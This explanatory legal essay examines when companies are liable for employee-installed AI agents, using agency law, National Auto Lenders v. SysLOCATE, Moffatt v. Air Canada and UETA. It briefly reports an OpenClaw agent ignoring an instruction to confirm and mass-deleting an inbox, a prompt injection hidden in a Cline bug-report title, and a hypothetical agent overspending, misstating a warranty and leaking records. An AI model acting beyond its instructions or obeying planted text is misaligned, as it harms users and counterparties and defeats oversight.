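# When an AI agent that an employee installed without approval binds the organization

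## Employee-installed AI agents and the law of acting for others

An employee-installed agent is an AI system that can take actions and that an employee has set up for work without the organization's approval. It may answer email, book meetings, place orders or move files. When it makes a bad contract or destroys something of value, an outsider who suffers a loss will usually seek compensation from the employer, whose name was on the message and who can better afford to pay. Whether the employer is responsible depends mostly on agency law, which governs people who act for others, and on the rules on employers' liability for their staff. These laws predate AI agents, and courts have decided very few disputes about agents that employees installed on their own, so most of the guidance comes by analogy from cases about human employees who used forbidden equipment or accepted terms they had no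 power to accept.

### From unapproved apps to unapproved agents

Employees have long brought their own software to work, and security staff call the AI version "shadow AI". With a chatbot, the main worry is the data employees enter, such as a customer list pasted into a website. The chatbot's output has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it, and Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, think this limits the harm. An AI agent acts without waiting for a person. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots", which carry out a whole task with little human involvement.

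The employee also gives the agent access to the company's systems. According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), personal agents reach work apps through passwords, API keys (secret codes that let a program use a service) and OAuth grants (permissions a user gives one program to use her account in another). These agents don't appear in the consoles companies use to manage the agents they know about. The agent then works under the employee's name, using her logins. A supplier who receives its order sees her address, and the company's own records may show only her account.

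Figures on how common this is are rough and tend to come from companies that sell a remedy. Adebayo (2026) reported in *Shadow AI is already inside your company* that four in five of the AI tools Reco observed ran without oversight from an IT department. Reco is a security company that sells control over such tools, and the data are its own. The count also includes AI tools of every kind, so it does not directly measure agents.

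The clearest example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that first appeared in November 2025 under an earlier name. It runs on the user's own computer. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) described it as most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including inbox, calendar, files and chat apps such as Teams and WhatsApp, and noted that it acts without waiting for a prompt. Much of its power comes from "skills", add-ons that let it open files, browse the web or run commands. Goldman (2026) explained in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that the software itself chooses when to use a skill and how to chain several together, so a small mistake in its permissions can grow into a large one.

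The agent does not always follow instructions either. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said she had told her copy to confirm before acting and then watched it mass-delete messages in her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

None of this reduced demand much at first. On a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people, including office workers, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops (Fortune, 2026). By then, employers had begun to forbid it. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported in early February that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told their staff not to use it at work. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices. According to the Korean outlet Bizhankook,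 the companies had concluded that their security systems could not control an agent with access to internal systems.

Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received similar warnings in March. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that several of them had to tell their superiors about any copies already installed so that these could be checked and possibly removed, which suggests that the authorities expected to find some. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that, for certain employees, the ban covered personal phones on the company's network. Interest in OpenClaw has fallen a good deal since its peak in March. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, described a new version with role-based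 permissions, approval controls and auditing, which bring it closer to something an organization could deploy itself.

An organization's ban on unapproved AI agents limits what an employee may do, but a supplier who receives an order from her agent has never seen the ban. A good part of agency law deals with limits on authority that outsiders don't know about.

### The vocabulary of agency law

Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) explains that agency is the simplest way the law can treat one person's acts as another's. The standard US statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). US judges often follow it, though it binds no court. Other common-law countries share the basic doctrines but differ in detail. The word "agent" can cause confusion because lawyers use it for a person who represents someone else, while programmers use it for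 software that acts.

A *principal* is a person or organization on whose behalf another acts. Agency arises when the principal and the agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. An employer is the principal of its employees. An outsider who deals with the organization through an employee is the *counterparty*.

*Actual authority* is the power a principal gives an agent, in words or by implication, to bind the principal. It covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose boss says only that a document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She probably has implied authority to choose a $150 courier over a $100 one. In Riedl and Desai's earlier version, the boss sets a $100 limit,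 and an assistant who spends $150 exceeds her authority and must pay the extra $50 herself.

An agent has *apparent authority* to bind a principal when the principal's own words or conduct led the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent had that authority. The agent's assurances alone are not enough, however convincing.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* recounts a dispute that shows a limit on apparent authority. The case concerns a human agent, so it is an analogy for anything an AI agent does. CSX Transportation was selling old railcars for scrap. A man with no post at another company, Recovery Express, had an email address on its domain because its officers had an interest in his business and let him use the office. He ordered railcars from CSX, took them away and paid with a check for $115,757.36 that bounced. A federal court held in 2006 that the email address alone gave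 CSX no reasonable ground to think he could commit Recovery Express. Otherwise, the judge wrote, every employee with company email "down to the night watchman" could sign what the president could.

In the other case, from 1917, the principal lost. Thomas Edison's record company sent an agent to engage singers for recitals, with instructions to promise payment only out of each recital's takings. He instead engaged them on the music trade's ordinary unconditional terms. The company was liable on his contracts because the singers didn't know of the restriction and had no reason to suspect it. So a counterparty can rely heavily on a job that normally carries a certain power, even if the employer has privately limited that power, but can rely very little on an email address alone.

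Under a related rule, *estoppel*, a principal can be liable even if it never made any such representation. The rule applies if the principal either carelessly caused the counterparty's mistaken belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it, and the counterparty justifiably changed its position as a result.

*Ratification* is the principal's later acceptance of an act that was unauthorized at the time. The principal can accept in words, or by conduct such as knowingly keeping the benefit of a deal that an employee had no power to make. The act then has the same effect as if it had been authorized from the start.

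*Vicarious liability* is an employer's liability for a wrong committed by an employee, even if the employer was not at fault. It covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence, and does not depend on whether the employer authorized them. For example, a delivery company may have to pay when one of its drivers negligently runs someone over.

*Scope of employment* is the range of employee conduct for which the employer is vicariously liable. English lawyers call it the course of employment. The American Law Institute's rule includes assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control, but excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers traditionally call such conduct a "frolic".

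### Why software is not a legal agent

In US agency law, an agency relationship requires two persons, and a computer program does not count as a person. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* cites section 1.04 of the Restatement, which limits "person" to individuals, governmental entities, and organizations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e to that section, computer programs can therefore be neither principals nor agents. They are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as are animals and inanimate objects.

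Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it cannot consent to act under a principal's control, owe the principal duties, or be sued for breaking them. DeMott, the Reporter (chief drafter) of the Restatement, compared a program that enters into transactions to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty equipment. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a frolic, meaning that she had gone off on business of her own. DeMott rejected the comparison with such an employee because, on her account, a program has no business of its own.

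That comment dates from around 2006, addresses much simpler programs, and limits its description to computer programs "at present". Powell reads those two words as leaving the question open for later systems. He argues that the drafters had in mind programs that merely follow their instructions, and that a system able to handle unanticipated events is different. Desai and Riedl, who wrote with current AI agents in view, still conclude that agency law applies to software only by analogy. They worry that legal personhood would bring liability shields with it and leave nobody accountable. The greater autonomy of current agents weakens the comparison with a typewriter, but the software still has no assets and cannot be sued, which matters more to a counterparty that wants its money back.

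### Three ways to classify the AI agent

The Restatement implies that an AI agent installed by an employee is her tool, so its acts are her acts. The company is therefore responsible for an order the software places or a deletion it makes only if the company would have been responsible had she done the same thing by hand. This test is harder to apply to actual authority, which depends on what the employee reasonably believed when she acted. If she was asleep when the software placed an order, she had no belief about that order. Arguably, the software is also the company's tool if it runs on company accounts and does company work.

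Another possibility is to treat the software like a *subagent*, a person whom an agent appoints to do part of her work for the principal. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent may appoint a subagent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so, and she is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The dispute would then be about whether the employee had authority to delegate work to the software, rather than about the $150 courier. If she had no such authority, the software's acts do not bind the company on this theory, and she may be liable to the company for the damage. Since a subagent must be a person, software fits the definition only by analogy.

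The chain of agents can also grow without the employee's knowledge. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, an AI coding assistant, and later slipped a malicious package into an official update. According to Krebs on Security, thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw without their owners' consent, so developers who had chosen only Cline now had a second agent.

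The remaining view treats the AI agent as an independent actor responsible for its own acts. Legal personhood would not automatically release anyone else from liability, because a legal person can be somebody's agent. But it would let both the employee and the company argue that a third party had done the harm, and the counterparty might be left with a claim against something that owns nothing. Air Canada lost a 2024 Canadian case in which it suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No court is known to have accepted this view, though scholars still disagree about all three classifications.

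### The purchasing coordinator

Suppose a purchasing coordinator is authorized to order up to $5,000 of goods for her company. She connects an AI agent to her work email without approval. The agent orders $48,000 of stock, wrongly tells a customer that a warranty covers a repair, deletes a supplier's shared order file, and sends 3,000 customer records to an outside service.

Her lack of approval is the same in all four events, but the law that governs them is not, and the company could be liable for one and free of another. They raise four questions:

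1. Does the company have to pay for the $48,000 of stock?
2. Does it have to answer to the customer for the false statement about the warranty?
3. Is it liable to the supplier for the loss of the order file?
4. Is it responsible, under data-protection law, for the 3,000 records that went to the outside service?

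## An employee clicks "I agree": National Auto Lenders v. SysLOCATE

Whether the company must pay for the $48,000 of stock depends on when an employee can commit her employer to a deal she had no power to make. Courts often face a small version of this problem, because employees click "I agree" on websites they need for their work. One detailed example is *National Auto Lenders, Inc. v. SysLOCATE, Inc.* (2011), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. It did not involve AI, so it is only an analogy for employee-installed agents, but it is a fairly close one because an employee using a website for routine work accepted terms his employer had refused.

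### The dispute over the GPS units

National Auto Lenders bought car loans from dealers in Florida and used GPS units to find the cars when borrowers stopped paying. Between March 2007 and April 2008, it bought 2,450 units from SysLOCATE and a partner company. National said many were defective and estimated its losses at about $2.5 million. Settlement talks began in August 2008.

During the talks, SysLOCATE posted new terms on the website where National tracked its cars, and nobody could use the site without accepting them. The terms limited what National could recover for the defective units and included an arbitration clause, which would have sent the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. National's chief marketing officer told all staff to stay off the site. National told SysLOCATE that only three named executives could accept such terms, and gave formal notice by email that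 "no user or subaccount user" had authority to do so.

SysLOCATE then became part of another company, Procon, whose website National needed to track about 1,900 other cars. The trial judge, Cooke (2010), described what followed in *National Auto Lenders, Inc. v. Syslocate, Inc*. On April 14, 2009, National's lawyer demanded payment for the defective units and asked Procon to send all communications on the matter to her. Three days later Procon posted new terms with another arbitration clause. National refused them, and on May 1 Procon's lawyer promised not to use them against the claims over the old units. That month Procon posted another set of terms, which applied retroactively and replaced all earlier agreements.

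Fifteen employees and five subcontractors of National had access to Procon's site. One of them, Ralph Long, clicked to accept the site's terms on May 29, and an unidentified colleague accepted a companion agreement on June 1. The terms then disappeared from the site. National's executives learned of them only when Procon asked the court to send the case to arbitration.

Procon argued that Long had apparent authority because he called himself a "manager" and, with National's knowledge, had corresponded with Procon about the terms of related agreements. The argument had some support. When National later had to prove what tracking service Procon had promised, its evidence included emails to and from Long, according to Cooke's second order in *National Auto Lenders, Inc. v. Syslocate, Inc* (April 2010). However, the chief marketing officer testified that he had agreed to that deal himself.

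The appeals court was willing to assume that Long's title and past dealings gave him apparent authority over some agreements. It still held that Procon could not reasonably rely on any employee's click in the dispute over the defective units, because National had repeatedly rejected such terms and had named the people who could accept them. A counterparty who knows of facts that cast doubt on an agent's authority must inquire, and Procon had not. Cooke had also pointed out that Procon knew people without authority used the site and had to click to track cars, which makes a click poor evidence that the company agreed to anything.

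Less than a week after losing before Judge Cooke in February 2010, Procon put up another click-to-accept agreement and blocked National's access until somebody accepted it. The 1,900 cars were worth about $18 million, half of National's assets. Cooke ordered Procon to restore access without making National accept new terms.

### The test for apparent authority

Cooke applied Florida's version of the test, which requires that the principal made a representation, and that the counterparty relied on it and changed its position as a result. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for another group of US states, is nearly the same. The American Law Institute's version doesn't require a change of position, only that the principal's words or conduct caused the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The difference hardly matters to a supplier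 who has already shipped the goods, because shipping them is a change of position.

A court therefore starts with the principal's own conduct, which need not be a statement. DeMott explains in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* that a company makes a representation to outsiders by putting someone in a job that customarily carries certain powers. Giving someone an email address also counts as conduct, but it conveys little. In the railcar case, *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc*, Young (2006) compared it to handing out business cards, company stationery or the keys to a company car. He found no decision in which any of these was enough by itself.

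The counterparty's belief must also result from that conduct. The man who ordered the railcars had given CSX an office address, a phone number and a fax number that he shared with Recovery Express. Young called these details "red herrings" because CSX had learned them from the man himself. CSX also pointed to the company's website, but it had no evidence that its salesman had relied on it before the sale. A supplier is thus in a better position if it looks up a buyer on her employer's staff page before shipping rather than after the bill goes unpaid.

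A belief must be reasonable even if the principal caused it. Procon failed this requirement. Young thought CSX was careless too, because it could have asked for a purchase order form before handing over the railcars to a stranger who had sent a badly written email late on a Friday afternoon.

Under this test, an employee cannot create apparent authority through their own claims. Otherwise anyone could gain power over a company's money by saying they had that power. Long's description of himself as a manager could help Procon only if National had given him the title or knowingly let him use it.

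An AI agent's claims about its authority have no more effect than an employee's. If the agent signs an order as "authorized purchasing manager", those words come from the software and the employee who set it up, not from the company. The supplier has to show that the company led it to believe the employee had authority to place the order. It could do so by showing that her managers had seen that signature on earlier orders and tolerated it.

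### Terms accepted by unknown users and by a spouse

National had warned its vendor, which many companies never do. In the California Court of Appeal's *Honor Finance v. Spireon* (2023), unidentified users had apparently accepted a vendor's successive terms for years. Honor Finance, another car lender, accused its former chief operating officer of buying over 30,000 GPS units from Spireon and reselling them to Honor Finance at a markup through a sham company. It sued Spireon for helping him. Spireon wanted arbitration and produced its login records. They showed that users of an "Honor Finance" account on one system had accepted Spireon's terms seven times between 2010 and 2014. On the next system, 45 users with Honor Finance email accounts had accepted them 81 times in about eight months.

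Honor Finance pointed out that the earliest acceptance in these records dated from February 2010, more than a year before the company existed, and that others dated from 2020 and 2021, after it had ceased operations. It also pointed out that an email address listed for the chief operating officer appeared to belong to an outside accountant, his alleged accomplice.

The trial judge refused arbitration because neither side had produced a signature. The appeals court reversed because people can agree to online terms by clicking or by other conduct. It left open whether the terms bound Honor Finance, and told the trial court to determine whether an agent of the company had accepted them, whether they were conspicuous enough, whether that user had accepted for the company or only for himself, and whether he had authority to bind the company. Spireon needed only one authorized acceptance of the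 version that governed the purchases. The opinion is unpublished, and California's rules generally forbid courts and parties to cite it.

An AI agent using an employee's login could leave the same kind of entry in a vendor's records as a person would. The vendor could not tell from the entry whether the employee had seen the terms or meant to accept them for her employer. Asking whether the terms were conspicuous also assumes that a person was looking at a screen. Statutes on automated contracting address this difficulty.

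A different problem arises when someone has permission to do a job that requires clicking "I agree." The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such a case in *Kirkham v. TaxAct* (Chung, 2025). Krysta Sessoms had her husband's permission to prepare his tax returns, and she accepted terms that included an arbitration clause in order to use TaxAct's software. Her husband later sued TaxAct, alleging that it had shared his personal information with Meta and Google. He declared that he had never let her make agreements for him or give up his right to a jury. TaxAct argued that he had placed no limits on how she filed the returns. Under Texas law, which governed the terms, an agent has implied authority to do whatever is necessary and proper to carry out her task.

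The trial court had refused arbitration because the facts about her authority were in dispute. The Third Circuit set that ruling aside so that TaxAct could first gather evidence about her authority. It took no position on whether TaxAct's argument was right, but it did decide that the terms were visible enough for a user who clicked to have agreed to them. The decision is not precedential. The law firm Tyson & Mendes reports that another court went further and held that an arbitration agreement a mother had accepted along with some tickets also bound a Ms. Engwiller under agency principles.

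The need to click helped TaxAct's argument but hurt Procon's, probably because the two companies relied on different kinds of authority. TaxAct could argue that a person told to do a job may reasonably think she has actual authority to take the steps it requires. Procon relied on apparent authority, and National had already told it not to trust appearances. Procon would have had a better case if National had told Long to track the cars and said nothing to anyone about terms.

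### Accepting the deal afterwards

An order that did not bind a company when an employee placed it can become binding if the company later approves it, which is called ratification. Procon also argued that National had ratified the agreement by continuing to use the tracking site. Both courts rejected this argument because a company must know the facts before its conduct can count as approval. National had objected at once to the April 2009 terms, and its executives did not know that the May terms existed. Long knew that he had clicked, but the courts considered what the people with power to approve the agreement knew. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with complete knowledge of the relevant events.

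A company can ratify a deal without saying so, and DeMott's *Ratification* describes two situations in which a court may infer that it has. The first is when the company stays silent, if past dealings would lead the counterparty to expect an objection to any deal the company did not want. The second is when the company keeps the benefit of the deal, though it can answer that it did not know how the benefit came about or that it had a separate right to it.

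DeMott gives the example of a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money. A Colorado court held in 2008 that he had not clearly done so, because nothing in the papers he signed indicated that taking the money would approve the settlement.

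Under most legal systems, a company that ratifies a deal must accept all of it. It also becomes responsible for any false statements that persuaded the supplier to agree. In the United States, it normally gives up its claims against the employee, unless it ratified only to avoid a loss.

Until the company decides whether to ratify, the supplier doesn't know whether it has a contract, and the company could use the delay to look for a better price elsewhere. US law lets the supplier withdraw before the company ratifies, while English law does not. In Germany the supplier can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence then count as a refusal. In Belgium a long silence counts as acceptance. A company that does not want the deal should therefore tell the supplier promptly and stop using whatever it received, so that a court has little from which to infer consent.

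### Inherent agency power

US law once had another way to hold a principal to an unauthorized deal. DeMott traces it to the 1920s, when the drafters of the first Restatement kept finding cases in which the principal had lost although the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority as they defined it. They called this category "the third bottle". In one of their examples, the owner of a grocery told its manager not to buy sugar, but the manager bought some from a seller who had never heard of the business before. Floyd Mechem, who led the drafting, thought the owner should not have to pay, but Warren Seavey, who took over when Mechem died, disagreed.

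Seavey argued that whoever controls a business and profits from it should pay for the predictable consequences of running it, including agents who sometimes disobey. His view prevailed in the second Restatement, published in 1958, which defined *inherent agency power* as a power that derives "solely from the agency relation" and exists to protect people whom agents harm or deal with. A supplier who had filled an AI agent's order would find Seavey's argument appealing, since the company stood to gain when the software did its work well.

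The third Restatement, with DeMott as Reporter, dropped the doctrine. She objects that the doctrine did not explain why the principal should pay, and thinks it had seemed necessary partly because the earlier definition of apparent authority was too narrow. Under the broader definition, making someone the manager of a grocery is itself conduct that a sugar seller can rely on. A separate rule covers an owner who conceals his existence and lets the manager trade as if the manager owned the shop.

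The doctrine could also protect a counterparty who had reason to doubt the agent's authority. In *Menard v. Dage-MTI* (Indiana, 2000), the court held a company to a contract made by its president, although the other side knew from earlier dealings that comparable transactions had needed the board's approval. Under that reasoning, National might have had to keep reminding Procon that its warning still applied. The American Law Institute now describes the second Restatement as completely superseded, but the Institute cannot overrule a state court, so a supplier in a state with decisions like *Menard* may still try the argument.

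### The $48,000 order

The purchasing coordinator knew her limit was $5,000, so she had no actual authority to place a $48,000 order, whether she typed it herself or left it to the software. On the view that the software is her tool, the company has to pay only if its own conduct made her appear to have that authority or if it later accepted the order.

Suppose first that the supplier is new and has received an email from her company address, perhaps with a confident signature that the software wrote. The railcar case is the closest analogy, and it suggests that the company does not have to pay. The match is imperfect because the man in that case had no job at Recovery Express, while she does work in purchasing. If the company's website lists her as purchasing coordinator and the supplier saw this before shipping, the company has made a representation about her. A private limit of $5,000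 would not undo that representation, just as Edison's private instructions did not defeat the singers' claims.

The outcome would then depend on whether people with her title ordinarily place orders of that size. A court would probably look at trade custom and whether the supplier should have asked for a purchase order or checked a credential before shipping $48,000 of goods to a first-time customer.

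A supplier who is used to large orders from her address has a much stronger case. Suppose the company has paid for six orders of about $40,000 each, all sent from that address. The payments are the company's own conduct, and the supplier can infer from them that orders of this size are acceptable. Cutting her limit to $5,000 the month before would not help the company. Under the American Law Institute's rule, apparent authority lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the orders are authorized, so the company needed to tell its suppliers about the change.

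The company's best defense would be that something about this order should have made the supplier suspicious. If a manager had countersigned each of the six earlier orders and nobody countersigned this one, the supplier should have asked why. An order for goods the company had never bought, sent at three in the morning in unfamiliar wording, might also warrant a phone call. It would probably not matter that the supplier did not know software had written the message, because the supplier relied on the company's past conduct in believing that the employee had authority.

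If the goods arrive and the company keeps them, even a new supplier may win through ratification. This depends mainly on who in the company knew of the order, and when. Warehouse staff who unpack the boxes do not ratify the order if they lack authority to approve a $48,000 purchase and do not know that anything is wrong. Once a manager with that authority has seen the invoice and learned that the coordinator exceeded her limit, selling the stock would be strong evidence of ratification. The company could not keep $5,000 worth and return the rest unless the supplier agreed. It is less clear whether the manager must also know that an AI agent placed the order. Arguably she need not, since the goods and the price are the same either way, although a company that had banned such agents might argue that this fact was material.

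A manager who wants to avoid the purchase should reject it in writing as soon as she learns of it and offer to return the goods. If staff have already used some of the stock, the supplier may have a claim for unjust enrichment, which covers the value of a benefit and does not require a contract. CSX's unjust enrichment claim failed because it had no evidence that Recovery Express benefited from the railcars. The company may also have to pay under estoppel if a manager ignored the supplier's confirmation and the supplier then turned away another buyer, because the company failed to correct a mistake it knew about.

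### The AI tool's own terms

The coordinator probably also clicked "I agree" when she installed the AI agent. The tool's terms may limit the vendor's liability or require arbitration, and they may state that the user has authority to accept them for her employer. That statement is her own claim, so it cannot create apparent authority. If the company has never dealt with the vendor, the vendor may have only her email address to rely on. If she signed up with a personal account and her own credit card, a court might well find that she accepted the terms only for herself, which is one of the possibilities the California court left open in *Honor Finance*.

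The vendor could still argue that she had actual authority. A company that bans unapproved AI tools has a good answer, at least if she knew of the ban. Without a ban, the vendor could argue, much as TaxAct did, that an employer who lets staff choose their own software must expect them to accept the terms that come with it. Foley & Lardner's *Company Bound by Click-Wrap License Agreement Even Though Click-Accepted by Vendor* describes a decision that gives this some support. An employee of the delivery company UPS had installed software for a customer and clicked through the license. The customer argued that it had never been able to review the terms, but the court held that the license bound it, partly because nobody who has installed software would be surprised by such terms. But that customer was the licensee, whereas the coordinator's employer may not even know that it has an AI agent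 on its systems.

The company's position weakens if its IT department discovers the tool and a manager with power to approve it lets the employee keep using it, because the vendor can then argue that the company has ratified the terms. The company could reply that it knew about the tool but had never seen the terms, though that reply would be harder to sustain if it tried to enforce them itself. Under a Texas rule that Chung mentions in *Kirkham*, a party that did not sign a contract but seeks its benefits cannot escape its burdens, including a duty to arbitrate. So if the company sued the vendor for breaking a promise in the terms, it would probably have to accept the arbitration clause in them.

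## The company's own chatbot: Moffatt v. Air Canada and the statutes on automated systems

The coordinator's AI agent also wrongly told a customer that a warranty covers a repair. Nobody meant to mislead him, and nobody at the company read the message before it went out. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision on a false statement by AI software. It deals directly with a company's liability for what its software tells a customer, but it is only an analogy for employee-installed agents because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website.

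### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that people who needed to travel at once, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

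Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline still refused the refund, so Moffatt claimed CA$880.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the claim as one for the tort of *negligent misrepresentation*. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found a duty of care in the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. He also accepted that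 Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The tribunal gave only brief reasons for finding the airline careless. Air Canada had argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its site, but it did not explain why a customer should trust the "Bereavement travel" page over the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. It also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision therefore offers little guidance on how much testing would have been enough, which is the question a better-prepared company would want to argue.

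Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02.

### The argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Read literally, that argument would also cover check-in staff, and employers are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The case became famous for that argument, but the wording is Rivers's summary, and the airline may never have put it that way.

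He called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

### How much weight the decision carries

According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. Business Law Today notes that *Moffatt* "is not a court decision", and no court has to follow it. Rivers decided the case on documents, without an oral hearing, under a procedure that lets the tribunal accept evidence a court would exclude. An employee represented Air Canada, which relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them. That defense failed for lack of proof, so another company with a clear disclaimer might do better. Rivers also seems to have made two addition errors, which left Moffatt $20 short.

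The reasoning is still likely to persuade other judges, because little of it is new. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. He also states the holding narrowly, as covering a chatbot on a company's publicly available commercial website.

### When an employee supplied the software

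Some of Rivers's reasoning does not depend on who installed the software. If a company cannot shift blame to its own chatbot as a separate legal entity, it can hardly do so with an employee's AI agent. The duty of care also carries over, because it arose from the airline's dealings with its customer, not from the chatbot.

His finding of carelessness is harder to apply to an AI agent that an employee installed without approval. Air Canada had chosen its chatbot and could have checked the answers against its own policy. A company can't check what an AI agent writes if it doesn't know the agent exists. A customer would have to show that the company was careless in some other way, for instance that managers knew staff were connecting AI agents to customer email and did nothing. Otherwise the customer would have to rely on the employee's carelessness and argue that the company is liable for it.

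Where the false statement appears may matter more than who installed the software. Suppose an employee connects an unapproved AI agent to the chat window on the company's website, or to the support address that the company prints on its receipts. The customer then has the same reason to trust the answer as Moffatt had, because the company has told customers to go there for information. If a company is responsible for all the information on its website, that should include answers in the chat window, whoever connected the software.

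A message from an individual employee's mailbox is a weaker case because, as in the railcar dispute, a company email address alone proves little.

### The false warranty statement

Suppose the customer's machine breaks and he writes to the purchasing coordinator because he has her address from earlier correspondence. Her AI agent replies that the warranty covers the repair, although the written warranty excludes this kind of damage. He pays a local workshop $2,000 and sends the company the bill.

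Fraud would be a poor fit, since it generally requires someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness, and the coordinator let an AI agent answer customers and did not read its answers. That is probably stronger evidence of carelessness than there was against Air Canada.

The customer, however, wants the company to pay. It may have to if her carelessness fell within the scope of her employment. Under a separate American Law Institute rule, a principal is also liable for an agent's misrepresentation if the agent had apparent authority to make statements of that kind. Her job title weakens the customer's claim under this rule, because few people would expect a purchasing coordinator to interpret a warranty. But if managers had forwarded warranty questions to her for months and customers had received her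 answers, the company would have led those customers to believe that she could speak on the subject.

The company could also argue that the customer should have read his warranty. Rivers rejected a similar argument, but he was comparing two parts of one official website, and Moffatt had no reason to know which was accurate. A customer who holds the signed warranty and relies on an email from the purchasing department has more reason to doubt the email.

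Even a customer who proves all this may recover nothing. Damages for negligent misrepresentation put the claimant in the position he would have been in without the false statement. If he needed the machine and would have paid for the repair anyway, the statement cost him nothing. If he would have scrapped the machine and bought a used one for $1,200, it cost him about $800. To claim the whole $2,000, he would have to argue that the reply was a binding promise to pay for the repair and show that the coordinator had actual or apparent authority to make it.

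On these facts, the customer would probably lose against the company. He would probably win if the AI agent had sent the same message from the company's published support address and he could prove a loss.

### The US statutes on "electronic agents"

Lawmakers began writing rules for contracts made by software long before AI agents could negotiate. The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to enact. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. It was meant to stop courts from refusing to enforce a deal merely because it was electronic, and its drafters insisted that it was not a general contracting statute.

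UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it, which easily covers an AI agent. The official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, much as the Restatement does. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

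Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, and one electronic agent can form a contract with a person. Massachusetts enacted the rule almost word for word in its own *Section 14*. According to the drafters, the intention that a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. The company therefore cannot avoid the $48,000 order merely because the coordinator was asleep when the software sent it.

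Under the same rule, an AI agent that clicks "I agree" on a website can form a contract even if no human saw the terms. But section 14 leaves the content of that contract to other law, so a court might still have to decide whether terms that no person could have noticed became part of it.

Whose contract it is depends on section 9, under which an electronic record is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". The drafters gave three examples of a purchase order that counts as a person's act:

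- The person types her own name on an emailed order.
- The person's employee types the name "pursuant to authority".
- The person's computer, programmed to order goods when stock reaches certain levels, sends an order with the person's name on it.

A supplier would compare the coordinator's AI agent to the computer in the last example, since it ran on the company's account and ordered the company's stock. The company would reply that it had not programmed the agent. An employee had set it up, and the example about employees applies only to those who act with authority. The company seems to have the stronger argument, because the drafters wrote that section 9 "does not alter existing rules of law regarding attribution".

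So the first step under UETA is to identify the person who used or programmed the machine, here the coordinator. Whether her act is also the company's depends on the ordinary rules about authority. Her lack of approval for the AI agent matters only to the extent that those rules make it relevant.

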